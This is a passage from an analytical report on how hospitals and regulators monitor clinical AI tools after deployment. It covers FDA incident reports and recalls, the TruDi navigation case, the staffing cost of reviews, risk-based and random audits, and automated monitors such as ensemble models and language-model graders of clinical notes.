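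Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence can also mislead when the model is confidently wrong. *FMMO* (2026) identifies the method's main limitation as its reliance on the model's own scores instead of true labels. The method therefore works only if the model is well calibrated. Calibration was the first thing to get worse in the four models that Kopanitsa followed, so the estimate could become unreliable just when the hospital needed it.

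Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for labels. This would save a hospital money if alarms were rare and usually reflected a real decline. But drift alarms miss some faults, so the hospital would still need to label a small random sample every month.

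## What incident reports, recalls and public files reveal

A hospital that labels a sample of scans every month can find out that a model has got worse, but regulators, buyers and researchers outside the hospital rarely see the result. They depend mostly on incident reports, recalls and the documents that agencies publish. Those records can reveal faults that users notice, such as a flipped image or an alert that never arrives. The brain-bleed model's fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would probably not show up in them, because a missed bleed enters the public record only if somebody recognises it as a software error.

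### How a report reaches FDA's database

FDA publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have a legal duty to report some events, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. A bleed that the model missed would usually get into the database through these steps:

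1. Somebody learns that the patient had a bleed and that the model did not flag it.
2. That person blames the software, at least in part.
3. He or she tells the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer decides that the miss is serious enough to report.
5. The manufacturer files a report, and FDA adds it to the database.

Most misses would probably stop at the first three steps. A radiologist who sees the bleed has little reason to complain. If the radiologist misses it too, the patient goes home with a normal report, and nobody knows there is anything to report. If the patient comes back worse and another scan shows the bleed, the doctors may blame the radiologist, who signed the first report.

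A missed finding did reach the database in 2019, recorded as an injury, after a patient's condition became urgent. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the case. The patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart analysis product, and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent catheterisation. The company then concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not the software.

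Some faults, such as poor calibration, do not show in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients when only 30 have it. None of the 100 cases looks like a malfunction, because any one patient with an 80% chance may turn out to be healthy. Doctors are also unlikely to report a tool they find so unhelpful that they ignore it.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send the FDA a quarterly update on changes to a model's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. The update would cover changes the manufacturer knows about, but not a new scanner that a hospital never tells it about.

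### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices and 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but in its table the four most-reported product types account for 82%.

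These two products are not necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may report more diligently than others. The products may also have more users, and those users can check results fairly easily, for instance by repeating a glucose test, whereas a patient whose scan comes back normal has no simple way to check it.

The number of reports is a poor guide to danger. Of the 943 reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the monitor was involved. Some of the glucose problems reported as malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. By contrast, a platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

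Many reports also lack basic facts. The event's location was missing or uninformative in all 943 reports, compared with 90% for medical devices in general, and the date was missing in 32%, compared with 22%. Without a date, an analyst cannot tell whether errors began after a software update.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found reports concentrated on a few devices. All 489 reports were about 36 of the 691 devices, and the rest had none. A Reuters investigation, republished as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may include AI faults that the person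 reporting did not recognise, but many AI devices are also scanners or monitors with other parts that can fail.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an earlier study of 266 reports, which found that 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. Where clinicians check a model's output, they should catch more errors than they let through, so the low share of near misses suggests that staff seldom report the errors they catch.

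Even when several reports describe the same AI fault, outsiders have trouble confirming it. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. It may well be right, but the public reports contain too little information to check.

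### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the manufacturer or FDA has decided that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

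Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. These shares describe the timing of recalls, so they do not show that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. Many of the AI devices were also new, so any recall had to come early, while the figure for all 510(k) devices comes from a study of devices authorised between 2008 and 2017.

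Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too fast. But large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them, so some of their extra recalls may reflect better surveillance.

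*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap narrowed once the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

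The type of product made more difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of software sold on its own. Equipment has more ways to fail, and its failures are easier to see. Lin and colleagues describe one recall for each of the 40 recalled devices in their own study. One was for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. Most of the others were for more conventional faults, including a probe handle that could crack, images that could appear flipped and software that was slow to start. Lee and colleagues could not count any corrections that companies made to models through ordinary updates without calling them recalls.

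Recalls also show how much the incident database misses. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Lin and colleagues found no adverse-event report for 26 of their 40. Some reports may exist under a different product name, and some companies may have found the fault in their own tests before it affected anyone. Either way, anyone relying on the incident database would have seen no sign of trouble with more than half of these devices.

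### Public files and the 9% figure

Outside the United States, even finding the reports is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulatory databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices used AI. The UK's public register did not disclose device names. The EU's shared database had no working section for incidents, so each country kept its own records. Regulators usually stored approvals, incidents and recalls separately, and a product could have different names in different countries. Ong and colleagues tried to sort incident reports with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough, so they screened reports by hand and analysed only a sample.

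Public files are also a poor source for counting how many manufacturers monitor their products. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after release, a figure often cited in arguments for stricter rules. They took it from an October 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues on gaps in reporting about FDA-approved AI devices. The 9% is therefore best read as the share of devices with a reported plan, and some of the other 91% may be monitored too.

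The same public summaries leave out much more than surveillance. Lin and colleagues found a sensitivity figure in only 24% of them. Some of the remaining devices do not detect anything, so they have no sensitivity to report, and a missing figure does not show that a manufacturer never tested its product's accuracy. Manufacturers also have to collect feedback on their devices whether or not a summary mentions it. The 9% could also overstate surveillance, because a company with a written plan may not be carrying it out.

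### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. The company said the software identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose.

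According to Reuters, FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 patients from late 2021 to November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

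Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate" that surgeons were using TruDi when the events took place. It said there was no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. Acclarent has denied the allegations in both lawsuits, which were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and a court order kept it from seeing some of the evidence.

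Reports rose from fewer than three to about 25 a year, which is a good reason to investigate. But the database does not record how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. If that number also rose about ninefold, reports per operation did not change. FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and users may report more once they suspect a problem.

Even a higher rate per operation would not prove that the AI was at fault. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of instruments, while the company described the AI as identifying anatomy and planning paths. FDA's recall database describes another possible cause of such errors, a mismatch between one version of TruDi's software and certain curettes (scraping instruments) that made the screen show the tip in the wrong place. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know whether the AI was in use during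 each operation and whether it could affect the position shown on the screen. They would also need the software version, the system's logs and the number of operations with and without AI.

The case also shows that public records can accumulate slowly. One of the two patients who had strokes underwent surgery in June 2022. The case's entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI harms, was created on 28 March 2026, nearly four years after that surgery and seven weeks after the Reuters investigation.

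### ECRI's reporting network and survey

ECRI, the nonprofit with the new FDA monitoring contract, is trying to collect the errors that official databases miss. It has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and has now added a specific way to report AI problems. Staff can report wrong outputs and near misses as well as injuries. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a safety risk. The service covers AI tools used in patient care as well as AI-enabled devices, so it can receive reports about note-writing software that FDA does not regulate. It still depends on someone noticing the error and taking the time to report it.

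ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools respondents had encountered most often were ambient scribes, which draft notes from consultations.

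The 9% represents about 11 people. It is a share of respondents, not of patients or AI outputs, so it does not measure how often the tools fail. ECRI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the respondents or how many people declined to answer. Those who had seen an error may have been more willing to take part. Even in a random sample of this size, the 31% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Managers may also hear about only some of the errors that doctors and nurses see. The 35% who were unsure are the most informative group, because knowing about such errors is usually part of their job.

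### What few reports can mean

A low number of incident reports could mean that a model rarely fails, that staff do not notice its failures, or that they notice but do not report them. Errors are probably not rare in clinical AI in general, because researchers who checked outputs systematically have found many, including clots that AI missed on routine CT scans and sepsis cases that Epic's model missed in Michigan.

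Serious harm may be rare even when harmful advice is common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the tool. An incident database that recorded only serious injuries might have contained nothing about the tool's harmful advice.

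The number of reports is also too crude a measure to reveal a moderate decline. Suppose 40 hospitals use the brain-bleed model, each with 500 bleeds a year, and staff report one miss in every 100. If sensitivity is 95% everywhere, the model misses 1,000 bleeds a year and staff file about 10 reports. If sensitivity falls to 85% at the 10 hospitals with the new scanner, misses rise to 1,500 and reports to about 15. But chance would produce 15 or more reports in about one year in 12 even if the model had not changed. And if the model stayed the same but staff reported two misses in every 100, there would be about 20 reports, which would suggest a larger decline than the real one.

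A hospital can find out which explanation applies by checking a random sample of cases that nobody reported. If it finds almost no errors, there are few reports because there is little to report. If it finds many, it can ask the clinicians involved whether they had noticed them. Clinicians who missed the errors need a better way to detect them, and those who noticed but said nothing need an easier way to report them.

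## Whether people can check so many models, sites and versions

A hospital can find unreported errors by checking a random sample of cases, but somebody has to do this for every model the hospital runs. Other hospitals cannot simply rely on the results. Each deployment, meaning one version of one model at one site, needs its own check because sites differ in their patients, equipment and settings. Kopanitsa found that conditions at a site can worsen a model's performance even when the model has not changed. An update also creates a new version to check at every site at once.

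### How the hours add up

Suppose hospitals use 1,600 models and each runs at 100 sites, for a total of 160,000 deployments. The model and site counts are invented, though 1,600 is close to the number of entries on FDA's list. Spending two hours reviewing each deployment every quarter would take 1.28 million hours a year, or about 710 full-time staff working 1,800 hours each.

The total is a simple multiplication, so doubling any of the numbers doubles the staff. Some of them could be much further out than others:

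| Assumption changed | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| None | 710 |
| 20 sites per model | 140 |
| 500 sites per model | 3,560 |
| One review a year | 180 |
| One review a month | 2,130 |
| Two extra reviews a year, after updates | 1,070 |
| One full test of sensitivity a year, instead of quarterly reviews | 7,470 |

Whether people can check this many models depends most on what counts as a review. In two hours, a reviewer can look at a dashboard, read a release note and open some cases. A reviewer who spent those two hours only on cases, at a minute each, would get through 120, but Kopanitsa's models each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes about 252 confirmed cases. If 5% of head scans show a bleed, someone would have to read 5,040 radiologists' reports to find that many, which takes 84 hours at a minute each.

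The number of sites per model is also very uncertain, because FDA's list does not record how many hospitals use each product. Hospital surveys offer a rough check on the 160,000 figure. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals that reported any uses had an average of 9.35 of the 16 on the survey's list. The United States has 4,376 nonfederal general acute care hospitals, which gives about 33,000 combinations of a hospital and a use. Reviewing each for eight hours a year would take about 150 staff. The real number of deployments is probably higher, since a radiology department with ten image-reading models counts as one use. But some of the listed uses, such as billing and scheduling, are not clinical.

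A country could employ seven hundred staff. Spread evenly over those 4,376 hospitals, they would provide less than six hours of work a week at each. Even the full tests would take fewer than two people per hospital. But the work requires people who understand both the medicine and the statistics, and some hospitals have fewer of them than others.

### What hospitals say they do

Conteh and colleagues cite a figure of 58.1% for US hospitals that monitored models after implementation in 2024. It comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey. The figure does not mean that the other 42% did no monitoring.

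ASTP/ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief on the same survey, gives the question's wording. Hospitals were asked what share of their predictive models they had evaluated, using their own or their health system's data, for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". Of the hospitals, 58% said all or most, about 20% said some or few, and 18% did not know. So the 58.1% is the share of hospitals monitoring all or most of their models, and the share monitoring any was 79%.

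Both figures may still overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. The question did not cover how often a hospital checked or what it measured, so a hospital that checked each model once, a month after switching it on, could truthfully answer "all models". *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the share monitoring most or all models slightly lower, at 53.3%. It used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the record system. About a third of its hospitals neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after release.

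Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share monitoring all or most models varied a lot by type, according to the federal brief:

| Type of hospital | Monitor all or most models |
|---|---|
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 53% |
| Urban | 62% |
| Rural | 51% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 47% |
| Part of a health system | 62% |
| Independent | 38% |

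The gap between hospitals in a system and independent hospitals is twice the gap between large and small ones. These are raw comparisons, and many independent hospitals are also small or rural. Still, one would expect this pattern if a central team did the checking for all the hospitals in a system.

About half of hospitals did not answer the survey, and Huang and colleagues found that these were more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses gave extra weight to similar hospitals that did answer, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that did not answer because they had no monitoring to report.

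The monitoring figures also cover only predictive models. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their record system rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks separately about monitoring of generative tools. It also asks whether hospitals routinely use an algorithm to flag brain bleeds on head CT, but it still does not ask how often anyone checks that algorithm.

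### Who does the work and who pays

In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. Several groups can bring different skills, but each may assume that another is doing the checking. In a separate survey by Black Book, a market research firm, a third of hospitals reported unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance teams, according to HIT Consultant (2025). Only 29% had an enforced policy that covered keeping an inventory of models, and 37% kept incomplete records of data inputs and model versions, so they may not know which version to review.

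Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be somebody's assigned job. Using a brain-bleed tool as an example, they separate three kinds of work: radiologists correct individual outputs, technical or safety staff look for drift across many cases, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Radiologists already read every scan, so correcting outputs adds little work. The other two kinds of work grow with each deployment. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. A safety officer who has one free afternoon a week to oversee 40 models would be in that position.

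Interviews suggest that even well-staffed hospitals started with very little monitoring. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, the chief medical informatics officer of a major academic centre recalled that about five years earlier the centre had monitored nothing. Its first rule was "just check it once a year at least for right now". Most of the institutions in the study used ad hoc methods. The problem remained in July 2026, when Digital Health Insights summed up health technology leaders' discussions at a Los Angeles summit as "Governance to launch is solved; governance to maintain is not".

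Part of the reason is that upkeep, unlike a launch, has no deadline. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* notes that maintaining old models competes with a team's constant stream of new projects. It advises hospitals to decide in advance who will check a model, how often, and who would be available to retrain it.

Good figures for the hours or cost per model are hard to find. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a 2026 review, describes how UW Health in Wisconsin uses dashboards, a multidisciplinary governance group and weekly reviews. If six people met for an hour each week, the meetings would take about 310 staff hours a year, not counting time spent labelling cases. The review warns that hospitals which treat this work as general IT overhead may not find out whether existing staff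 can absorb it without neglecting other services.

Budgets give an indirect idea of what hospitals can afford. In a late 2025 Black Book survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by Advisory Board (2025), the median hospital had set aside 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget for AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8% at large systems and 2.3% at small hospitals, which also have smaller budgets. This money also has to cover work such as reviewing purchases and writing policies, so monitoring gets only part of it.

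Regulators could not make up the shortfall by reviewing deployments themselves. A team of 20 specialists has 36,000 hours a year, enough to give the two-hour quarterly review to 4,500 of the 160,000 deployments, or fewer than 3%. In March 2025 the US health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, but said device reviewers and inspectors would keep theirs. Analysing performance data from hospitals takes different skills from either job. Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight from approval to real-world use, and argues that this will help only if somebody properly enforces and funds the monitoring.

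A regulator or accreditor can cover more hospitals by checking each one's procedures instead of its models. The Joint Commission's AI certification partly works this way. It requires hospitals to show that they train staff on the AI tools they use, according to HIT Consultant. At 40 hours per hospital, reviewing the procedures of all 4,376 hospitals would take about 100 staff. Reviewers would find a hospital that had stopped checking its models, but they could pass one that checked them on schedule with a poor measure.

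### Ranking models by risk

The most common proposal for saving work is to check riskier models more often than others. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in a science advisory for the American Heart Association, call for evaluation and monitoring in proportion to risk, and report that local practice varies considerably. University Hospitals in Cleveland is refining how it reviews new tools so that oversight matches the risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*.

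Suppose reviewers in the invented example check the riskiest 10% of deployments every month, the next 30% once a year and the rest never. At two hours a review, this takes about 270 staff instead of 710, and reviewers spend most of their time on the deployments where a failure would do the most harm.

It also leaves 96,000 deployments that nobody looks at. Some will be left out because somebody misjudged their risk. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that, in the 2023 hospital survey, hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care. A follow-up model that wrongly ranks patients as low-risk can keep them from getting an appointment without any obvious error. Small harms can also add up. A note-writing tool that omits one important fact in every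 thousand notes may look safer than a sepsis model, but a hospital group producing a million notes a year would have a thousand such omissions.

A ranking can go out of date too. If a hospital buys a tool to sort routine scans and the emergency department later starts using it overnight, the tool keeps its old low ranking unless somebody reports the change. Hospitals should rank a model again whenever its users or purpose change, as well as when the vendor updates it.

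### Auditing a random sample

Random audits can cover the deployments that a ranking leaves out. If a regulator picks 800 of the 160,000 deployments each year and runs the full 84-hour test on each, it needs about 37 staff.

If 80 of the 800 fail, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the regulator can estimate that about 7% of all deployments have declined, give or take three percentage points. The estimate differs from the 10% failure rate because the test is sometimes wrong, but it would still be better than any estimate from incident reports. Hospitals and manufacturers would also not know in advance which deployments to prepare.

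Random audits are much worse at finding a particular fault than at estimating the overall failure rate. A faulty deployment has a 1 in 200 chance of selection each year. If a fault affects ten hospitals with the same scanner, a year's audit has about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. The chance reaches 92% only when 500 sites share the fault. Audits therefore suit a regulator that wants to know how common failures are and whether they are increasing, but not a hospital that wants to know whether its own brain-bleed model is working.

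An auditor could be more likely to find problems by sampling risky models more heavily, as long as every deployment has some chance of being selected and the auditor corrects for the uneven sampling when estimating the national rate.

### Sharing one review between similar sites

Sharing reviews and tests among similar sites saves the most work. If the 100 sites using each model fall into five groups of 20 with the same version, similar equipment and similar patients, reviewers would have 8,000 groups to check instead of 160,000 deployments. Quarterly two-hour reviews of each group would take about 36 staff. Fully testing sensitivity in every group would take about 370 staff a year, roughly half the number needed for superficial reviews of every site.

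Faults at a single site go unseen because a ten-point drop at one of 20 hospitals lowers the group's average by only half a point. A broken data feed, a badly chosen alert threshold or a ward where staff have stopped responding to alerts could easily affect one hospital alone. Missing or late inputs, the main problem in Kopanitsa's study, can also differ completely between hospitals with identical software.

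Each site would therefore still need to check briefly whether the model receives all the cases it should, which version is running, and whether the number of flags has changed. These checks take little expertise and cover several of the most likely local faults.

Someone also has to keep the groups up to date. A hospital that replaces its scanner should move to another group, so the people running the review have to find out about the replacement.

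### Retiring little-used models

Hospitals can also reduce the number of deployments. UW Health tracks how much staff use the licences it pays for, which would help it identify tools that few people need. Retiring a fifth of the 160,000 deployments would save about 140 of the 710 staff. The benefit is larger than the staff saving alone, because a little-used model produces few cases and may take years to test properly.

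Low use is a poor measure of a model's value. A model for a rare condition may run ten times a year and matter each time. Another model may have few users because it is faulty, and a hospital that switches it off without investigating may never learn how it affected earlier patients. Other hospitals where the same product is widely used would then get no warning. Before retiring a model, a hospital should find out why staff stopped using it and tell the vendor if the reason was wrong outputs.

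After the model is switched off, nobody will be counting the cases it used to catch. If radiologists relied on its flags to decide which scans to read first, some patients with bleeds may wait longer, and a monitoring programme that covers only active models will not record these delays.

### Small and rural hospitals

A small rural hospital that does 60 head scans a month and finds three bleeds a month would need seven years to collect 252 bleeds. If its brain-bleed model's sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, missed bleeds would rise from about two a year to about five, which could easily be chance. The hospital could check all 720 of the year's reports in only 12 hours and still not know whether the model had got worse.

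Hospitals with few cases also tend to have few specialists. They may have no informatics team, and perhaps no radiologist on site to settle a disagreement between the model and a report. Critical access hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI than other hospitals with similar characteristics, but Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference for generative AI. Generative AI is therefore reaching hospitals that have little experience of checking predictive AI.

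With a risk ranking, this hospital would know which model to worry about, but it would not have more cases. Auditors who picked the hospital at random would learn almost nothing from a year of its data. Of the four methods, only sharing addresses the shortage of cases. Fifty such hospitals would together find 150 bleeds a month and could run the test after two months. A company that reads scans remotely for many small hospitals would be well placed to organise this because it already has the scans and reports.

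A fault confined to one small hospital would still be very hard to detect from accuracy figures. The practical defence is to investigate each known miss and ask the vendor for a new test whenever the scanner, software or data feed changes. A hospital that cannot do even this might reasonably decide not to use the model. But if that hospital has no radiologist at night, its patients may also be the ones who would benefit most from an early warning of a bleed.

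## Whether software can monitor clinical AI

A hospital without enough reviewers can hand some of the checking to an automated monitor, which is software, often itself a model, that checks the outputs of a clinical AI model. It can check another thousand cases at little extra cost, whereas human review hours grow with every model, site and version. Some monitors only record what the clinical model did, while others judge whether its answer was right, and those judgments can be wrong.

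### Recording every output and version

PACS-AI is an open-source platform that hospitals install on their own computers to run imaging models from different developers. Its developers and early users, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe its use at six Canadian hospitals and research centres. The platform handles each scan as follows:

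1. It checks the hospital's image archive for new scans, usually every 60 seconds.
2. It reads the technical details stored with each scan to decide which models should run.
3. It runs those models and shows the results in the viewer where clinicians look at the images.
4. It logs the input, output, time, model version and what the clinician did with the result.
5. It lets the clinician rate the result, and asks for a reason if the rating is negative.

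The published usage figures come from one site, the Montreal Heart Institute. Over about six weeks in summer 2026, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries received 607 jobs, and 92 of them (15%) failed. According to the log, all 92 failed because the studies contained no images of the type the models read, so the failure rate is not by itself evidence of a serious fault.

Over 13 weeks, clinicians at the institute gave 638 ratings, and 78% were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for missing an important finding and 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the results, and clinicians looked more often at flagged or disputed cases, so the 78% does not measure accuracy.

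The platform's developers had more success catching defects before clinicians saw any output. Their audit found heart-ultrasound models missing required files and a model whose description named the wrong type of image. They also found that different versions of a common software library processed images differently, which changed the results. Each model now comes with ten test exams, and a new site must reproduce the expected results before using the model.

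For the brain-bleed model, a log like this would show that flags fell from 950 to 710 a year when the new scanner arrived, but not why.

### Five models checking a sixth

Fang and colleagues at Stanford built an ensemble monitoring model, which estimates whether a brain-bleed model is right about each scan. It has five submodels with different designs, all trained to find brain bleeds. Each analyzes the same scan as the main model, and the software counts how many agree with the main model's answer. If four of the five agree, agreement is 80%.

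The software then converts agreement into a confidence level and shows it to the radiologist as red, yellow or green. Red means confidence in the main model's answer has decreased and the radiologist should look more closely. The monitor needs only the scan and the main model's answer, so it can check a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

The researchers tested the monitor with an FDA-cleared brain-bleed model on nearly 3,000 stored scans. They examined results with bleeds in 30%, 15% and 5% of scans to represent emergency, inpatient and outpatient care. They counted a warning about a correct answer as a false alarm.

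The monitor worked best on scans where the main model had reported a bleed. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that it raised accuracy on these scans by up to 38.57%, but doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. False alarms stayed below 1% at all three rates of bleeding.

The monitor was less useful when the main model reported no bleed. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, 98% of these negative answers were already correct, and the monitor's false alarms often outweighed its benefit. The balance was best when 30% of scans showed a bleed. In the hypothetical hospital, where 5% do, the monitor should therefore help more with the main model's false flags than with its missed bleeds, which are more dangerous.

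Results on stored scans also can't show how radiologists would respond to the warnings. They might learn to ignore red, or read a scan less carefully when they see green.

The monitor did almost as well when trained on scans from 4,592 patients, a quarter of the training data, as when trained on all of it. However, developers would have to train a new set of submodels on labelled scans for each clinical task. Performance also differed by sex, age and race. The monitor's own errors were mostly on very faint bleeds and on features that resemble bleeds, which radiologists also find difficult.

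### Language models as graders

Generated text has no single right answer, so it needs a different kind of monitor. A hospital or vendor can give a language model the draft note and its source material, such as a transcript of the consultation, and have it score the note on each criterion in a list written by clinicians. Software can then pass the note, send it to a clinician or block it.

Volume is the main reason to use graders. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites one vendor whose product drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Language models can also help check image-reading AI, as they do in ACR's registry. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes a similar method.

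FDA is paying for a large test of language models that grade radiology reports. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes Cognita's contract, which runs for 18 months from 22 June 2026. The company plans to have several language models, which it calls a jury, grade human-written and AI-generated reports from about a million exams. The software will combine their grades and send serious disagreements to radiologists, who will decide whether the drafting model made an error, the jury was inconsistent or the case was ambiguous.

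A million exams would be especially useful for studying rare conditions. Studies with human readers usually cover a few hundred cases, so they would probably include no examples of a condition that appears in one exam in 10,000. A million exams would include about 100. Cognita also plans to compare results by patient group, care setting and scanner manufacturer.

This is a plan, and the contract runs until December 2027. Radiologists would mainly see cases where the graders disagreed, so a report that every grader wrongly passed might never reach them unless Cognita also sent them a random sample. Cognita belongs to the Radiology Partners group, which uses clinical AI itself, and Akshay Chaudhari, who leads the project, also co-led the Stanford ensemble study. It would be sensible for somebody outside the group to repeat the main tests before FDA relied on the jury.

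### How graders compare with clinicians

In some comparisons, automated graders look about as reliable as doctors. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that talk to patients, a jury of language models scored within one point of clinicians in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion, with clinical safety the lowest. On triage quality, the jury was within one point of clinicians 84% of the time, while clinicians were within one point of each other 70% of the time.

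But one point can separate an acceptable answer from an unsafe one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* summarises work by Gershon and colleagues, who tested graders on a decision-support system for children's medicine. The graders agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when told to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

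Overall agreement can also hide missed errors, as concordance did in the brain-bleed example. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a grader that passes every note agrees with clinicians on 95 of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists agreement rates, correlation and kappa (agreement beyond chance) as the measures studies commonly report. These measures don't show how many unsafe notes a grader passed.

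Graders may also be too lenient, which is a dangerous error in a safety monitor. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and four language models judged whether 50 AI answers were suitably cautious when key facts were missing. All four models approved more answers than the stricter clinician, though 50 answers are too few to measure the gap precisely.

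The most detailed evidence concerns omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of a grader that compared notes with the transcript. They made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, created by removing, adding or changing a fact in one note. The graders scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or changed facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions. Guessing would achieve 50%.

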